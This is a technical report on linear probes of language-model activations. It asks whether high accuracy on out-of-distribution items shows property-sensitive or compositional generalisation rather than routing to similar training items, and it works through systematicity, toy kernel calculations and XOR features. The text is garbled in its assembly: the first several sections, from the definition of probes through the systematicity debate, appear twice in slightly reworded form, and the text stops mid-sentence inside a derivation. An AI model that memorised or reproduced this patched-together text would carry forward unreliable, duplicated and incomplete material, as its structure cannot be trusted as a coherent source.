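# Does high probe accuracy on out-of-distribution items show compositional or property-sensitive generalisation in language models?

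## Probes, new test items and two explanations of a correct answer

A probe is a small classifier or regression trained on a neural network's internal activations to predict a property of the input, such as the part of speech of a word or the truth of a sentence. In this report the network is usually a language model, and it stays frozen while the probe learns. When the probe predicts well on inputs outside its training set, researchers conclude that the activations carry information about the property. Alain and Bengio (2016) used the name in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* for classifiers they attached to image-recognition networks. Researchers soon used the method to study what language models encode about grammar and meaning.

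Many studies also test the probe on out-of-distribution items, which come from a different source than the training items or are constructed differently. For example, a probe trained on statements about cities might be tested on statements about chemistry. If it still separates true from false, the model may represent truth itself. Alternatively, each new item may resemble a training item that happens to have the same label, in which case a classifier that goes by resemblance will answer correctly without any sensitivity to truth.

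### How a probe is trained and scored

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. A stack of layers then transforms these vectors one after another, and at each layer the vector for a token also takes in information from other tokens in the text. The numbers in these vectors are the activations. To build a probe, a researcher feeds labelled inputs to the model, records the vector $h_\ell$ at some layer $\ell$, and fits a classifier to the pairs of vector and label. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research, give the general form of a linear probe as

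$$\hat{y} = g(W h_\ell + b),$$

where training sets the weights $W$ and the offset $b$. For regression, $g$ usually leaves its input unchanged; for classification it is the softmax function, which turns scores into probabilities. With a yes-or-no property this amounts to logistic regression:

$$P(\text{yes} \mid h_\ell) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h_\ell + b)}},$$

with $w$ and $b$ chosen to make the training labels as probable as possible. Geometrically, $w$ is a direction in the space of activations, and the probe answers "yes" to every vector on one side of a flat boundary at right angles to it.

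Alain and Bengio compared their probes to thermometers because a probe must not disturb the model it measures, so no training signal flows from the probe back into the model. They also noted that fitting such a classifier is a convex problem, so the fit cannot get stuck in a local optimum. Researchers score probes on held-out items and usually repeat the process for each layer. In ResNet-50, an image classifier, the probes' error on held-out images fell from 99% at the input to 31% at the last layer probed. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes a probe on layer 12 of Llama-3-8B, a small open language model, that tells unambiguous truths from falsehoods with 94% accuracy after some preprocessing.

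High accuracy on held-out items shows only that a classifier of this kind can recover the property from the activations, which Barez and colleagues describe in terms of decodability. It doesn't show whether later layers use the information. The probe may also have learned something that correlates with the property, as word frequency does with part of speech. Even an untrained network can improve a probe's accuracy. Alain and Bengio found that passing images of handwritten digits through layers with random weights cut a linear probe's error from 8% to 2%.

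### New to what?

A language model is pretrained on a very large body of text and often fine-tuned on a smaller one. The probe is trained afterwards. A test item can therefore be new to the probe, to the model's fine-tuning data or to its pretraining text, and an item that is new in one of these senses is often not new in another. For example, a sentence that the researcher kept out of the probe's training set may appear word for word on thousands of web pages.

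Hupkes, Giulianelli and colleagues (2022), in *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP*, made this distinction one axis of a classification that they applied to 619 generalisation experiments. They call it the locus of the shift, meaning which two data sets differ. The shift can be between training and test data, fine-tuning and test data, or pretraining and later data. A probe adds one more training set. They also distinguish types of shift. In a covariate shift, the distribution of inputs $p(x)$ changes while the labelling $p(y \mid x)$ stays the same, which is what a researcher intends when moving a truth probe from statements about cities to statements about chemistry.

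It is easier to know whether an item is new to the probe than whether it is new to the language model. The researcher picks the probe's training items and can list them, but developers of large models often do not publish the pretraining text, as Hupkes and colleagues note. In *Rule Extrapolation in Language Models*, Mészáros, Ujváry and colleagues (2024) define an out-of-distribution input as one with vanishing probability under the training distribution, and concede that it is not obvious what qualifies for complex real-world data. In a probing paper, "out-of-distribution" therefore nearly always means new to the probe, and the term alone does not show that an item is new to the language model.

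*The Validity of Evaluation Results* (2023) reports an experiment on tests of recombination in which the researchers replaced words with ones absent from pretraining. The accuracy of pretrained models dropped drastically, while that of models without pretraining did not. Part of the pretrained models' earlier success had therefore depended on having seen the words before. They may still have been able to recombine familiar words, and failed on the new ones because they had no usable representation of them, so a fair test item has to be familiar in some respects. As Niklasson and van Gelder (1994) pointed out in *Can Connectionist Models Exhibit Non-Classical Structure Sensitivity?*, nobody could use the invented word "zork" properly in a sentence without knowing at least whether it is a noun or a verb.

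### How new? Systematicity and its degrees

An older debate in cognitive science concerned the same issue. Fodor and Pylyshyn (1988), in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, observed that any English speaker who can say that John loves the girl can also say that the girl loves John. They called this property systematicity. Someone who had only memorised a phrase book would lack it, since one can learn any page of a phrase book without the others. They explained systematicity by arguing that the two thoughts consist of the same parts in different arrangements, so a mind that can form one has what it needs to form the other. They concluded that mental representations have parts and a syntax, and that the neural networks of the day, whose representations had neither, were the wrong model of the mind.

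This ability is now called compositional generalisation, which means giving correct answers on new combinations of known parts, where the answer comes from the parts and how they are combined. *Measuring Compositional Generalization* (2019) illustrates how to test for it with questions about films. The training set contains "Who directed Inception?" and "Did Christopher Nolan produce Goldfinger?", and the test set contains "Did Christopher Nolan direct Goldfinger?", which combines parts of the training questions in a new way.

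But new compounds differ in how far they depart from the old ones. Hadley (1992), in *Compositionality and Systematicity in Connectionist Language Learning*, graded systematicity by the novelty of the sentences a network can handle. At his lowest level, weak systematicity, the sentence is new but every word has already appeared in the same grammatical position. A network trained on "John loves Mary", "Jim loves John" and "Mary loves Jim" needs only weak systematicity to handle "Mary loves John". A quasi-systematic network can also handle embedded sentences, provided each embedded word has held the same position in some simple training sentence. It can process "Bob knows that Mary saw Tom" if it has been trained on something like "Jane saw Tom". Strong systematicity requires correct handling of words in positions they never occupied in training. Hadley's example is a child at the zoo who hears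 "this is an otter" and soon afterwards says that this otter is chasing the other one, using "otter" as a subject for the first time. His 1994 definition of strong systematicity, which Vegner, de Souza and colleagues (2025) restate in *Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models*, also requires handling words in new positions inside embedded clauses.

Hadley used the levels to argue that one network's high test accuracy was weaker evidence than it looked. Mark St. John and James McClelland had trained the network on 1,750 of the 2,000 sentences that ten nouns and ten verbs allow in a simple pattern, and it interpreted 97% of the remaining 250 correctly. But any given noun fills any given position in 200 of the 2,000 sentences. A noun could be missing from a position in the training set only if all 200 of those sentences were among the 250 test items, which is practically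 impossible if the test items were drawn at random, as Hadley assumed. The result therefore supports weak systematicity but doesn't test the stronger kinds.

Niklasson and van Gelder answered with a network that transformed logical formulas, turning "p implies q" into "not-p or q" and back. They trained it on the 126 transformations without the symbol *s* and tested it on the 162 that contained *s*. It got all of them right in all five runs. The test formulas thus contained a new part, which ranks higher on their six-step scale of novelty than a familiar part in a new position. But a separate network had produced vectors for all the symbols from their place in a hierarchy, and it built the vector for *s* from the information that *s* was a proposition, like *p* and *q*. Although the main network had never processed *s*, it had been trained extensively on similar vectors.

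The wider dispute is still open. Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, found that a network trained specifically to recombine struggled with rules even slightly outside its training distribution. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (2025) says the gap between networks and people is the smallest it has been, and adds that people also depart from the symbolic ideal. Vegner and colleagues think much of this literature measures the wrong thing, because Fodor and Pylyshyn made a claim about representations and most benchmarks test behaviour. They cite experiments in which animals passed a test of the relation "same or different" by responding to how varied a set of items was, without grasping the relation. I think probes only partly avoid this problem. They take their input from inside the model, but their accuracy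 is still a score on a task, and the model and probe together can reach that score in more than one way.

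## Probes, new test items and two explanations of a correct answer

A probe is a small classifier or regression model that researchers train on a neural network's internal activations to predict a property of the input, such as a word's part of speech or whether a sentence is true. The network's weights stay fixed while researchers train the probe. If the probe predicts well on inputs outside its training set, researchers conclude that the activations carry information about the property. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, used the name for classifiers they attached to image-recognition networks. Researchers also use probes to study what language models encode about grammar and meaning.

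Many studies also test the probe on out-of-distribution items, which come from a different source than the training items or are constructed differently. For example, a probe trained on statements about cities might be tested on statements about chemistry. If it still separates true statements from false ones, the model may represent truth itself. But the probe could also get the same score if each new item resembles some training item that happens to have the same label, because a classifier that relies on resemblance would then answer correctly without being sensitive to truth.

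### Training and scoring a probe

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. A stack of layers then transforms these vectors one after another, and along the way the vector for a token takes in information from other tokens in the text. The numbers in these vectors are the activations. To build a probe, a researcher feeds labelled inputs to the model, records the vector $h_\ell$ at some layer $\ell$, and fits a classifier to the pairs of vector and label. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research, give the general form of a linear probe as

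$$\hat{y} = g(W h_\ell + b),$$

where training sets the weights $W$ and the offset $b$. For regression, $g$ usually leaves its input unchanged; for classification it is typically the softmax function, which turns scores into probabilities. With a yes-or-no property this amounts to logistic regression:

$$P(\text{yes} \mid h_\ell) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h_\ell + b)}},$$

where training picks $w$ and $b$ so as to make the training labels as probable as possible. Geometrically, $w$ is a direction in the space of activations, and the probe answers "yes" to every vector on one side of a flat boundary at right angles to it.

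Alain and Bengio compared their probes to thermometers because a probe should measure the model without changing it, so no training signal flows from the probe back into the model. They also pointed out that fitting such a classifier is a convex problem, so the fit cannot get stuck in a merely local optimum. Researchers score probes on held-out items and often fit one at each layer. In ResNet-50, an image classifier, the probes' error on held-out images fell from 99% at the input to 31% at the last layer probed. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes a probe on layer 12 of Llama-3-8B, a small open language model, that tells unambiguous truths from falsehoods with 94% accuracy after some preprocessing.

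High accuracy on held-out items shows only that a classifier of this kind can recover the property from the activations, which Barez and colleagues describe as decodability. It doesn't show whether later layers use the information. The probe may also have learned something that correlates with the property, as word frequency does with part of speech. Even an untrained network can help a probe. Alain and Bengio found that passing images of handwritten digits through layers with random weights cut a linear probe's error from 8% to 2%.

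### New to what?

A language model is pretrained on a very large body of text and often fine-tuned on a smaller one, and the probe is trained after that. A test item can therefore be new to the probe, new to the model's fine-tuning data, or new to its pretraining text, and it can easily be new in one of these senses but not in another. For example, a sentence that the researcher kept out of the probe's training set may appear word for word on thousands of web pages.

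Hupkes, Giulianelli and colleagues (2022), in *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP*, made this distinction one axis of their classification of 619 generalisation experiments. They call it the locus of the shift, meaning the stages of training and testing between which the data differ. A probe adds one more training set to these stages. They also classify shifts by type. In a covariate shift, the distribution of inputs $p(x)$ changes while the labelling $p(y \mid x)$ stays the same. Researchers intend this kind of shift when they move a truth probe from statements about cities to statements about chemistry.

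Researchers choose a probe's training items and can list them, but the pretraining text of large models is often not public, as Hupkes and colleagues note. In *Rule Extrapolation in Language Models*, Mészáros, Ujváry and colleagues (2024) define out-of-distribution data as data with vanishing probability under the training distribution, and concede that it is not obvious what qualifies when the data is complex and drawn from the real world. Unless a probing study documents the model's own training data, it is safest to read "out-of-distribution" as "new to the probe".

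*The Validity of Evaluation Results* (2023) reports an experiment on tests of recombination in which the researchers replaced words with ones absent from pretraining. The accuracy of pretrained models dropped drastically, while models without pretraining showed no such drop. Part of the pretrained models' earlier success had apparently depended on having seen the words in pretraining. This doesn't show that they had failed to recombine anything. A model may have no usable representation of a word it has never seen, so a fair test item has to be familiar in some respects. Niklasson and van Gelder (1994) made a similar point in *Can Connectionist Models Exhibit Non-Classical Structure Sensitivity?*, noting that nobody could use the invented word "zork" properly in a sentence without knowing at least whether it is a noun or a verb.

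### How new? Systematicity and its degrees

An older debate in cognitive science was about the same issue. Fodor and Pylyshyn (1988), in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, observed that native speakers who can say in English that John loves the girl also know how to say that the girl loves John. They called this property systematicity. Someone who had memorised a phrase book would lack it, since one can learn any part of a phrase book without the rest. They argued that the two thoughts have the same parts in different arrangements, so a mind that can form one has what it needs to form the other. They concluded that mental representations have parts and a syntax, and that connectionist networks, the neural networks of the day, were therefore the wrong account of how the mind is organised.

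Compositional generalisation is the ability to answer correctly on new combinations of known parts by working out the answer from the parts and the way they combine. *Measuring Compositional Generalization* (2019) illustrates how to test for it with questions about films. The training set contains "Who directed Inception?" and "Did Christopher Nolan produce Goldfinger?", and the test set combines parts of these into a new question, "Did Christopher Nolan direct Goldfinger?"

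But new compounds differ in how far they depart from the old ones. Hadley (1992), in *Compositionality and Systematicity in Connectionist Language Learning*, graded systematicity by the novelty of the sentences a network can handle. At his lowest level, weak systematicity, the sentence is new but every word has already appeared in the same grammatical position. A network trained on "John loves Mary", "Jim loves John" and "Mary loves Jim" needs only weak systematicity to handle "Mary loves John". Quasi-systematicity extends this to embedded sentences, provided each embedded word has held the same position in some simple training sentence. A network at this level can process "Bob knows that Mary saw Tom" if it was trained on sentences like "Jane saw Tom". Strong systematicity requires correct handling of words in positions they never occupied in training. Hadley's example is a child at the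 zoo who learns "otter" when her mother points at one, and soon afterwards says that this otter is chasing the other one, using the word as a subject for the first time. His 1994 version extends the strong level to sentences with embedded clauses, as Vegner, de Souza and colleagues (2025) restate in *Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models*.

Hadley used the levels to argue that a result from St. John and McClelland supports weak systematicity but leaves the stronger kinds untested. They trained a network on 1,750 of the 2,000 sentences that ten nouns and ten verbs allow in a simple pattern, and it interpreted 97% of the remaining 250 correctly. But any given noun fills any given position in 200 of the 2,000 sentences. The network could have missed seeing a noun in some position during training only if all 200 of those sentences were among the 250 test items, which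 is practically impossible if the test items were drawn at random, as Hadley assumed.

Niklasson and van Gelder answered with a network that transformed logical formulas, turning "p implies q" into "not-p or q" and back. They trained it on the 126 transformations without the symbol *s* and tested it on the 162 that contained *s*. It got all of them right in all five runs. They considered this test harder than one with a familiar symbol in a new position, because the symbol itself was new. But a separate network had produced the vectors for all the symbols from their place in a hierarchy, and it built the vector for *s* from the information that *s* was a proposition, like *p* and *q*. So although the main network had never processed *s* before the test, it had been trained extensively on vectors for other propositions.

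The wider dispute is still open. Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, found that a network trained specifically to recombine struggled with rules even slightly outside its training distribution. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (2025) argues that the gap between networks and people is the smallest it has been, and that people also depart from the symbolic ideal. Vegner and colleagues object that Fodor and Pylyshyn made a claim about representations, whereas most benchmarks test behaviour. They cite experiments in which some animals passed a "same or different" test by responding to how varied the items were, without reasoning about the relation. Probes may avoid only part of this problem, because although they take vectors from inside the model as input, their accuracy is still a score on a task, and the model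 and probe together can produce the same score in more than one way.

### Following the property or following a neighbour

A classifier shows property-sensitive generalisation if its answers on new items follow the property of interest even when other resemblances point the other way. Routing to familiar items means answering a new item with the label of the training items it most resembles, whatever the resemblance consists in. The purest case is a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives a test item $x$ the label of its single most similar training item:

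$$\hat{y}(x) = y_{i^*}, \qquad i^* = \arg\max_i \, s(x, x_i).$$

The similarity $s$ might count shared words or compare activation vectors. A linear probe does not store its training items, so routing here describes a pattern in the probe's answers. Working out when fitted weights produce that pattern takes some algebra.

In *Distinguishing rule- and exemplar-based generalization in learning systems*, Dasgupta, Grant and Griffiths (2021) borrow a closely related distinction from research on human category learning. A rule-based decision uses the fewest features that will support the category boundary, while an exemplar-based decision relies on similarity to known examples across many or all features. They treat the two as ends of a continuum.

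Tracking a property need not involve composition. For example, a probe for "red" can track colour perfectly without combining anything. Detecting "John is the one who loves" is harder, because the probe must distinguish "John loves Mary" from "Mary loves John", which contain the same words in a different order.

Routing can happen in the probe or in the language model. An activation vector also encodes information other than the property, such as topic and wording, and the probe may give weight to any feature that happened to separate its training items. Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, report signs of this in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, where the directions that their deception probes weighted heavily appeared to encode surface features of the training source. Routing in the model is harder to detect. Suppose the activations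 for "The capital of Latvia is Riga" fall on the "true" side only because that string of words is common in the pretraining text. The probe then reads its direction correctly, but that direction tracks how familiar the wording is to the model. Training the probe on more varied items could fix routing in the probe but would not fix routing in the model.

When a probe gives a correct answer, it can also be unclear how much is due to the model and how much to the probe. *What are They Thinking?* (2026) mentions a common criticism of probing, that the probe may learn the feature instead of only detecting it. Answers that follow the property would then be correct partly because of the probe.

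### A toy case

Suppose the property is "red" and the training set has four items. A red striped square and a red striped triangle are labelled "yes", and a blue dotted circle and a blue dotted star are labelled "no". Each item has a colour, a pattern and a shape, so we can measure the similarity between two items by counting the attributes they share.

A red striped star is new because no training item combines those attributes. It shares two attributes with each of the red items, one with the blue dotted star and none with the blue dotted circle. Both explanations predict the correct answer, since the star is red and its nearest neighbours are labelled "yes". Testing more items like this one therefore can't show which explanation is right.

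A red dotted circle, by contrast, shares only its colour with the red striped square and the red striped triangle, but shares both pattern and shape with the blue dotted circle. A classifier that uses the property would answer "yes", and one that uses the nearest neighbour would answer "no". This makes the red dotted circle a conflict item, meaning a test item that has the property but most resembles training items without it, or the reverse. The blue striped square is an example of the reverse. A test set needs both kinds, because a classifier that always answered "yes" would get every item of the first kind right.

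| Test item | Most attributes shared with a "yes" item | Most attributes shared with a "no" item | Nearest neighbour | Rule "red" | Rule "striped" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red striped star | 2 | 1 | yes | yes | yes |
| Red dotted circle | 1 | 2 | no | yes | no |
| Blue striped square | 2 | 1 | yes | no | yes |
| Blue striped circle | 1 | 2 | no | no | yes |

The last column is needed because colour and pattern coincide in the training set. A probe that outputs "no" for the red dotted circle may be copying the label of a neighbouring training item, or it may have learned the rule "striped", which fits all four training items as well as "red". The blue striped circle separates these two explanations, because copying the neighbour would give "no" and the stripe rule would give "yes". A wrong answer on one conflict item is therefore evidence against sensitivity to the intended property,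 but it doesn't show what the probe used instead.

A correct answer also needs careful interpretation, because the count above weights every attribute equally. Suppose a shared colour counts $w_c$, a shared pattern $w_p$ and a shared shape $w_s$. The red dotted circle then scores $w_c$ against the nearest red item and $w_p + w_s$ against the blue dotted circle. If $w_c$ exceeds $w_p + w_s$, a nearest-neighbour classifier also answers "yes". On these items it acts as a colour detector, which is a small example of the continuum of Dasgupta and colleagues. Whether an item is a conflict item depends on the measure of similarity, so a study that uses conflict items has to state its measure.

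High overall accuracy can hide failure on the conflict items. If 95 of 100 test items are like the red striped star and five are like the red dotted circle, the equal-weight nearest-neighbour classifier scores 95% but gets all five conflict items wrong.

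## What theory says about accuracy on unseen items

### Weighing a score against its rival explanation

A test score supports one hypothesis over another only if the rival hypothesis made that score less likely. Write "property" for property-sensitive generalisation and "routing" for routing to familiar items. Bayes' rule then gives

$$\frac{P(\text{property} \mid \text{score})}{P(\text{routing} \mid \text{score})} = \frac{P(\text{property})}{P(\text{routing})} \times \frac{P(\text{score} \mid \text{property})}{P(\text{score} \mid \text{routing})}.$$

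The last fraction is the likelihood ratio. If it is close to 1, even a high score barely changes the odds.

How strongly a high score supports the property hypothesis depends on the test items, as an example with invented numbers shows. A high score here means that the probe gets at least 85% of the items right. On ordinary new items, such as the red striped star, a probe that follows the property might score high with probability 0.9, and a probe that routes might do so with probability 0.8. The likelihood ratio is 0.9/0.8, about 1.1, so a high score should move someone who started at even odds to 53% for the property hypothesis. On conflict items, a probe that follows the property might still have a 0.9 chance of a high score, but a probe that routes might have only a 0.05 chance. The ratio is then 0.9/0.05 = 18, and a high score should move the same person to 95%.

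Measuring what routing would score on ordinary items is more useful than adding more of them. A nearest-neighbour baseline on the same test items replaces the guess of 0.8 with a measurement. If the baseline gets 60% where the probe gets 90%, even ordinary items are evidence against routing, or at least against routing by that measure of similarity.

A low score on conflict items favours routing, but perhaps only weakly. The same numbers give a ratio of 0.95/0.1, or 9.5 to 1. However, researchers usually want to know whether the model's activations encode the property, and a probe can fail on conflict items even when they do. If that happened half the time, the ratio would be only 0.95/0.5, or 1.9 to 1. How often it happens depends on how training sets the probe's weights.

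### A linear probe as a sum of similarities

Take a linear probe without an offset, $f(x) = w \cdot h(x)$, and train it by gradient descent from $w = 0$. The gradient of the loss on training item $i$ is a multiple of that item's activation vector $h_i$, so every step adds multiples of training vectors to $w$. The final weights are therefore $w = \sum_i a_i h_i$ for some coefficients $a_i$, and

$$f(x) = \sum_i a_i \, h_i \cdot h(x) = \sum_i a_i \, K(x_i, x).$$

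The kernel $K$ measures the similarity of two items by the dot product of their activation vectors. If the probe fits its training targets $y_i$ exactly, the coefficients solve the equations $\sum_j K(x_i, x_j)\, a_j = y_i$. The resulting weight vector is the shortest that fits the targets, because any other solution adds a vector at right angles to all the training vectors, which increases the length without changing the fit. Ridge regression, which penalises long weight vectors, gives the same form with slightly different coefficients.

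Every such probe is thus a weighted vote of its training items, even one that detects the property perfectly, so the algebra alone can't distinguish routing from property use. It does show that we need to examine which similarities the representation makes large and which coefficients the training set produces.

### The toy case in numbers

In the toy case from the previous section, the training items were a red striped square and a red striped triangle ("yes") and a blue dotted circle and a blue dotted star ("no"). We can represent each item with a one-hot code, which gives every attribute value its own coordinate, set to 1 if the item has that value and 0 otherwise. With two colours, two patterns and four shapes, an item is a vector of eight numbers, and the dot product of two items counts the attributes they share. Colour has its own coordinates, so the representation encodes this property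 perfectly. The targets are +1 for "yes" and −1 for "no".

Each training item has similarity 3 with itself, 2 with the other item of its class and 0 with the items of the opposite class. The coefficient $a$ of each red item solves $3a + 2a = 1$, so it is 1/5, and each blue item gets −1/5. The red dotted circle shares one attribute with each red item, two with the blue dotted circle and one with the blue dotted star. Its score is

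$$f = \tfrac{1}{5}(1 + 1) - \tfrac{1}{5}(2 + 1) = -0.2,$$

so the probe answers "no", which is wrong.

The probe gives red and striped weights of +0.4 each, blue and dotted −0.4 each, and every shape either +0.2 or −0.2. A pure colour detector, with +1 on red and −1 on blue, would fit the training items equally well, but its squared length is 2, compared with 0.8 for the probe's weights. Minimum-norm fitting picks the solution with the smallest squared length, so it spreads weight over every feature that coincides with the label in training. As a result, the probe gets eight of the twelve unseen combinations right and misses the same four as a nearest-neighbour classifier.

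The two classifiers can disagree if the representation changes. Suppose a shared colour adds $g$ to the similarity instead of 1. The score of the red dotted circle becomes $(2g - 3)/(2g + 3)$, which is positive when $g$ exceeds 1.5, but a nearest-neighbour classifier is correct only when $g$ exceeds 2. When $g$ is between 1.5 and 2, the linear probe is right and the nearest-neighbour classifier is wrong, even though both use the same similarities and training items.

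A better training set also corrects the probe's error. With $g = 1$ again, adding a red dotted square ("yes") and a blue striped circle ("no") means that pattern no longer coincides with colour. Solving the equations again gives weights of +2/3 on red, −2/3 on blue, 0 on both patterns, and +1/3 or −1/3 on each shape. The red dotted circle now scores 2/3 − 1/3 = +1/3, which is correct.

| Item | Correct answer | Score with four training items | Score with six training items |
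|---|---|---|---|
| Red striped star | yes | +0.60 | +0.33 |
| Red dotted circle | yes | −0.20 | +0.33 |
| Blue striped square | no | +0.20 | −0.33 |
| Blue dotted triangle | no | −0.60 | −0.33 |

The activations are the same in both columns, so the earlier failure didn't show that colour was missing from them.

The new probe gets all ten remaining combinations right, but none of them is a conflict item any more. Nearest neighbours give the right label for four and are tied for the other six. The red dotted circle, which used to be a conflict item, is now tied because it shares two attributes with the newly added red dotted square and two with the blue dotted circle. Researchers who change a probe's training set therefore have to work out again which test items are in conflict.

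Another option is to restrict the probe's input without changing the training set. A probe given only the colour coordinates could only detect colour. Yoo and Skapars try something similar with real activations. They find the principal components of the training source (the directions along which its activations vary most), try to filter out those that carry spurious correlations, and train the probe on the rest.

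*A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026) reports a failed transfer in networks with random weights. Linear probes reached 20.6–28.9% accuracy on fresh text with numbered sentences, but 11.1–12.2% on the same text without the numbers. Removing the numbers also shortened the input and shifted every token's position, and the paper cautions that the failure doesn't show that the information was lost.

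### Which new combinations a sum can reach

Lippl and Stachenfeld (2024), in *When Does Compositional Structure Yield Compositional Generalization?*, worked out what a fixed representation with a minimum-norm linear readout can do on new combinations of known components. They call this a kernel model, and a linear probe on frozen activations is an example. They assume the representation is "compositionally structured", meaning that the similarity of two items depends only on how many components they share. The one-hot code above meets this condition.

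Their main theorem says that the output for a test item $x$ with components $z$ is always a sum

$$f(x) = \sum_{J \in \text{Conj}(z)} f_J(z_J),$$

where $\text{Conj}(z)$ contains every group of the item's components that occurred together in at least one training item. With the original four training items, the red dotted circle can draw on a value for red, one for dotted, one for circle and one for dotted-and-circle, because the blue dotted circle had that pair. It has no value for red-and-dotted. The proof starts from the sum of similarities. Similarity depends only on overlap, so one can sort the training items by which components they share with the test item, and each group then contributes an amount that depends only on the shared components.

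With two components, the restriction is severe. The parts of a new pair have never occurred together, so the output must be the sum of one number for each part, $f_1(z_1) + f_2(z_2)$.

Some properties don't fit that form. In a task that Lippl and Stachenfeld call transitive equivalence, six items fall into two hidden classes, {A, B, C} and {D, E, F}, and the task is to classify whether two items belong to the same class. A model trained on A = B and B = C should generalise to A = C. Suppose the pairs (A, C), (D, F), (A, F) and (D, C) are all new. The first two should get positive scores, so $f_1(A) + f_2(C) + f_1(D) + f_2(F)$ must be positive. The other two should get negative scores, so $f_1(A) + f_2(F) + f_1(D) + f_2(C)$ must be negative. These two sums are identical, so no kernel model of this kind can get all four pairs right.

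Ordering looks similar but is different, because a model can infer A > C from A > B and B > C by giving each item a rank and subtracting one rank from the other. The result is a sum with one number for each item.

Lippl and Stachenfeld prove that a layer of random nonlinear features between the input and the readout preserves the compositional structure in the limit of infinite width. With such a layer, the model can fit any training set, including one for transitive equivalence, but on new pairs it is still limited to sums.

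Networks that change their features during training can overcome the limit. Lippl and Stachenfeld trained small networks on transitive equivalence. Those with very small initial weights, which encourage feature learning, generalised correctly, and their hidden units had identical weights for equivalent items. Those with large initial weights, whose features barely change during training, failed as predicted. A probe can't change the language model's features either, but the model learned them in pretraining.

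If a linear probe succeeds on new pairs for a property that isn't a sum over parts, the representation must supply more than the parts. The language model may have computed the relation in an earlier layer. Or the vectors of A, B and C may resemble one another, in which case (A, C) lies near (A, B) and routing gives the right answer. Lippl and Stachenfeld exclude such similarity by definition, so that combination is the only possible basis for generalising. We can't do the same for a language model, because related words tend to have similar vectors.

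For a property such as "red", success on new combinations shows much less. The probe only needs a value for each part, with the relevant part's value outweighing the others, and none of these values has to depend on how the parts combine.

Real representations meet the assumption only roughly. Lippl and Stachenfeld checked 1,800 image models trained by other researchers to separate factors such as shape and position. On a scale from 0 (perfect compositional structure) to 1 (none), the models scored between 0.5 and 0.9. Averaged over many versions of each task, their outputs on new combinations were still close to sums, and none generalised systematically on transitive equivalence. But the theory's finer predictions, about the size of errors on additive tasks, failed for these models. Lippl and Stachenfeld did not test large language models.

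### Memorisation leak and shortcut bias

Even when a sum would solve the task, training may not find the right one. Lippl and Stachenfeld describe two such failures, which both depend on how strongly the representation encodes whole combinations relative to single components. They measure this with salience. For two components, $S(1;2)$ is the share of the similarity that comes from each single component, and the rest, $1 - 2S(1;2)$, comes from sharing the exact pair. The one-hot code has $S(1;2) = 0.5$, so it encodes no pairs.

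If the representation does encode pairs, minimum-norm fitting puts some of the weight on them. That weight helps on the training items and is useless on new pairs, an effect that Lippl and Stachenfeld call a memorisation leak. They solve one case exactly. The model sees two symbols that stand for numbers and has to output the sum, and the training set contains every pair in which at least one symbol belongs to a chosen set of $p$ symbols. Provided the values average zero both in that set and overall, the output on new pairs is the true sum multiplied by

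$$m = \frac{p \, S(1;2)}{1 + (p-2)\, S(1;2)}.$$

When $S(1;2) = 0.4$ and the training set is built around the single symbol for zero, $m$ is 2/3, so the model outputs 4 where the answer is 6. With three such symbols, $m$ rises to 0.86. Image-recognition networks trained on pairs of pictures showed the same kind of shrinkage, which mostly decreased with larger training sets, as predicted.

A leak can leave accuracy unchanged, because a yes-or-no probe is scored on the sign of its output, and multiplying the output by 2/3 doesn't change the sign. In a small example closer to probing, the label depends only on the first of two components, and the second never varies in training. The margin is 1 on training items and $S(1;2)/(1 - S(1;2))$ on test items, which is again 2/3 when the salience $S(1;2)$ is 0.4. The probe gets every clean test item right, but noise will flip its answers more easily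 than on training items.

Shortcut bias is more harmful. Consider a task where each input has a context and two features. Each feature indicates category 1 or 2, and the context determines which feature gives the answer. In the hardest version, Lippl and Stachenfeld trained on every item except those whose first feature indicates category 2 and whose second indicates category 1. In two thirds of the training items, the answer has the same number as the context. A model can therefore get those items right from context alone and memorise the rest. On the held-out items, the context always predicts the wrong answer.

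The kernel models scored 100% on these items when pairs of components were salient enough relative to single components, and 0% otherwise. In an easier version with fewer combinations held out, context predicted only 9/16 of the training answers, and a much wider range of representations succeeded. Deep image networks similarly scored above chance on the easier versions and below chance on the hardest. A model can score 0% here even if its representation encodes the context and both features without error.

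### XORs of arbitrary features

The exclusive or (XOR) of two yes-or-no features is true when exactly one of them is true. It isn't a sum over parts, for the same reason that transitive equivalence isn't. If language models nevertheless encode the XORs of arbitrary features, there is an argument that linear probes should never stay accurate when the dataset changes.

Suppose a probe for truth is trained on statements about cities and tested on statements about chemistry. Let $a$ be "the statement is true" and $b$ be "the statement is about chemistry", and suppose the activations encode $a$, $b$ and their XOR along three orthogonal directions. In training $b$ is always false, so the XOR always equals $a$, and the probe puts weight on both the $a$ and XOR directions. In the test $b$ is always true, so the XOR is always the opposite of $a$. If the two directions are equally strong, their contributions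 cancel and the probe does no better than chance. The same goes for any other feature that is constant in training and different in the test, even if it has nothing to do with truth.

The premise holds surprisingly often. In one example, statements about cities begin with either "Alice:" or "Bob:", and some contain the word "not". A linear probe on a middle layer of Llama-2-13B, an open language model, can tell almost perfectly whether a statement begins with "Alice:" or contains "not", but not both. The model has no obvious use for this combination, which is the XOR of the two features. After the model's weights are shuffled, the probe does no better than the 75% it could get by detecting whether at least one feature is present, so the XOR isn't just a by-product of having many dimensions.

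Yet the conclusion is wrong, or at least far too strong. In the same model, a truth probe trained on the "Alice:" statements works well on the "Bob:" statements, though transfer from plain statements to negated ones is worse. The weak point in the argument is the assumption that all directions are equally strong. Let the activations vary by $\alpha$ along the direction for $a$ and by $\beta$ along the direction for the XOR. A minimum-norm probe weights them in proportion to $\alpha$ and $\beta$, and its margin on the test items, relative to training, is

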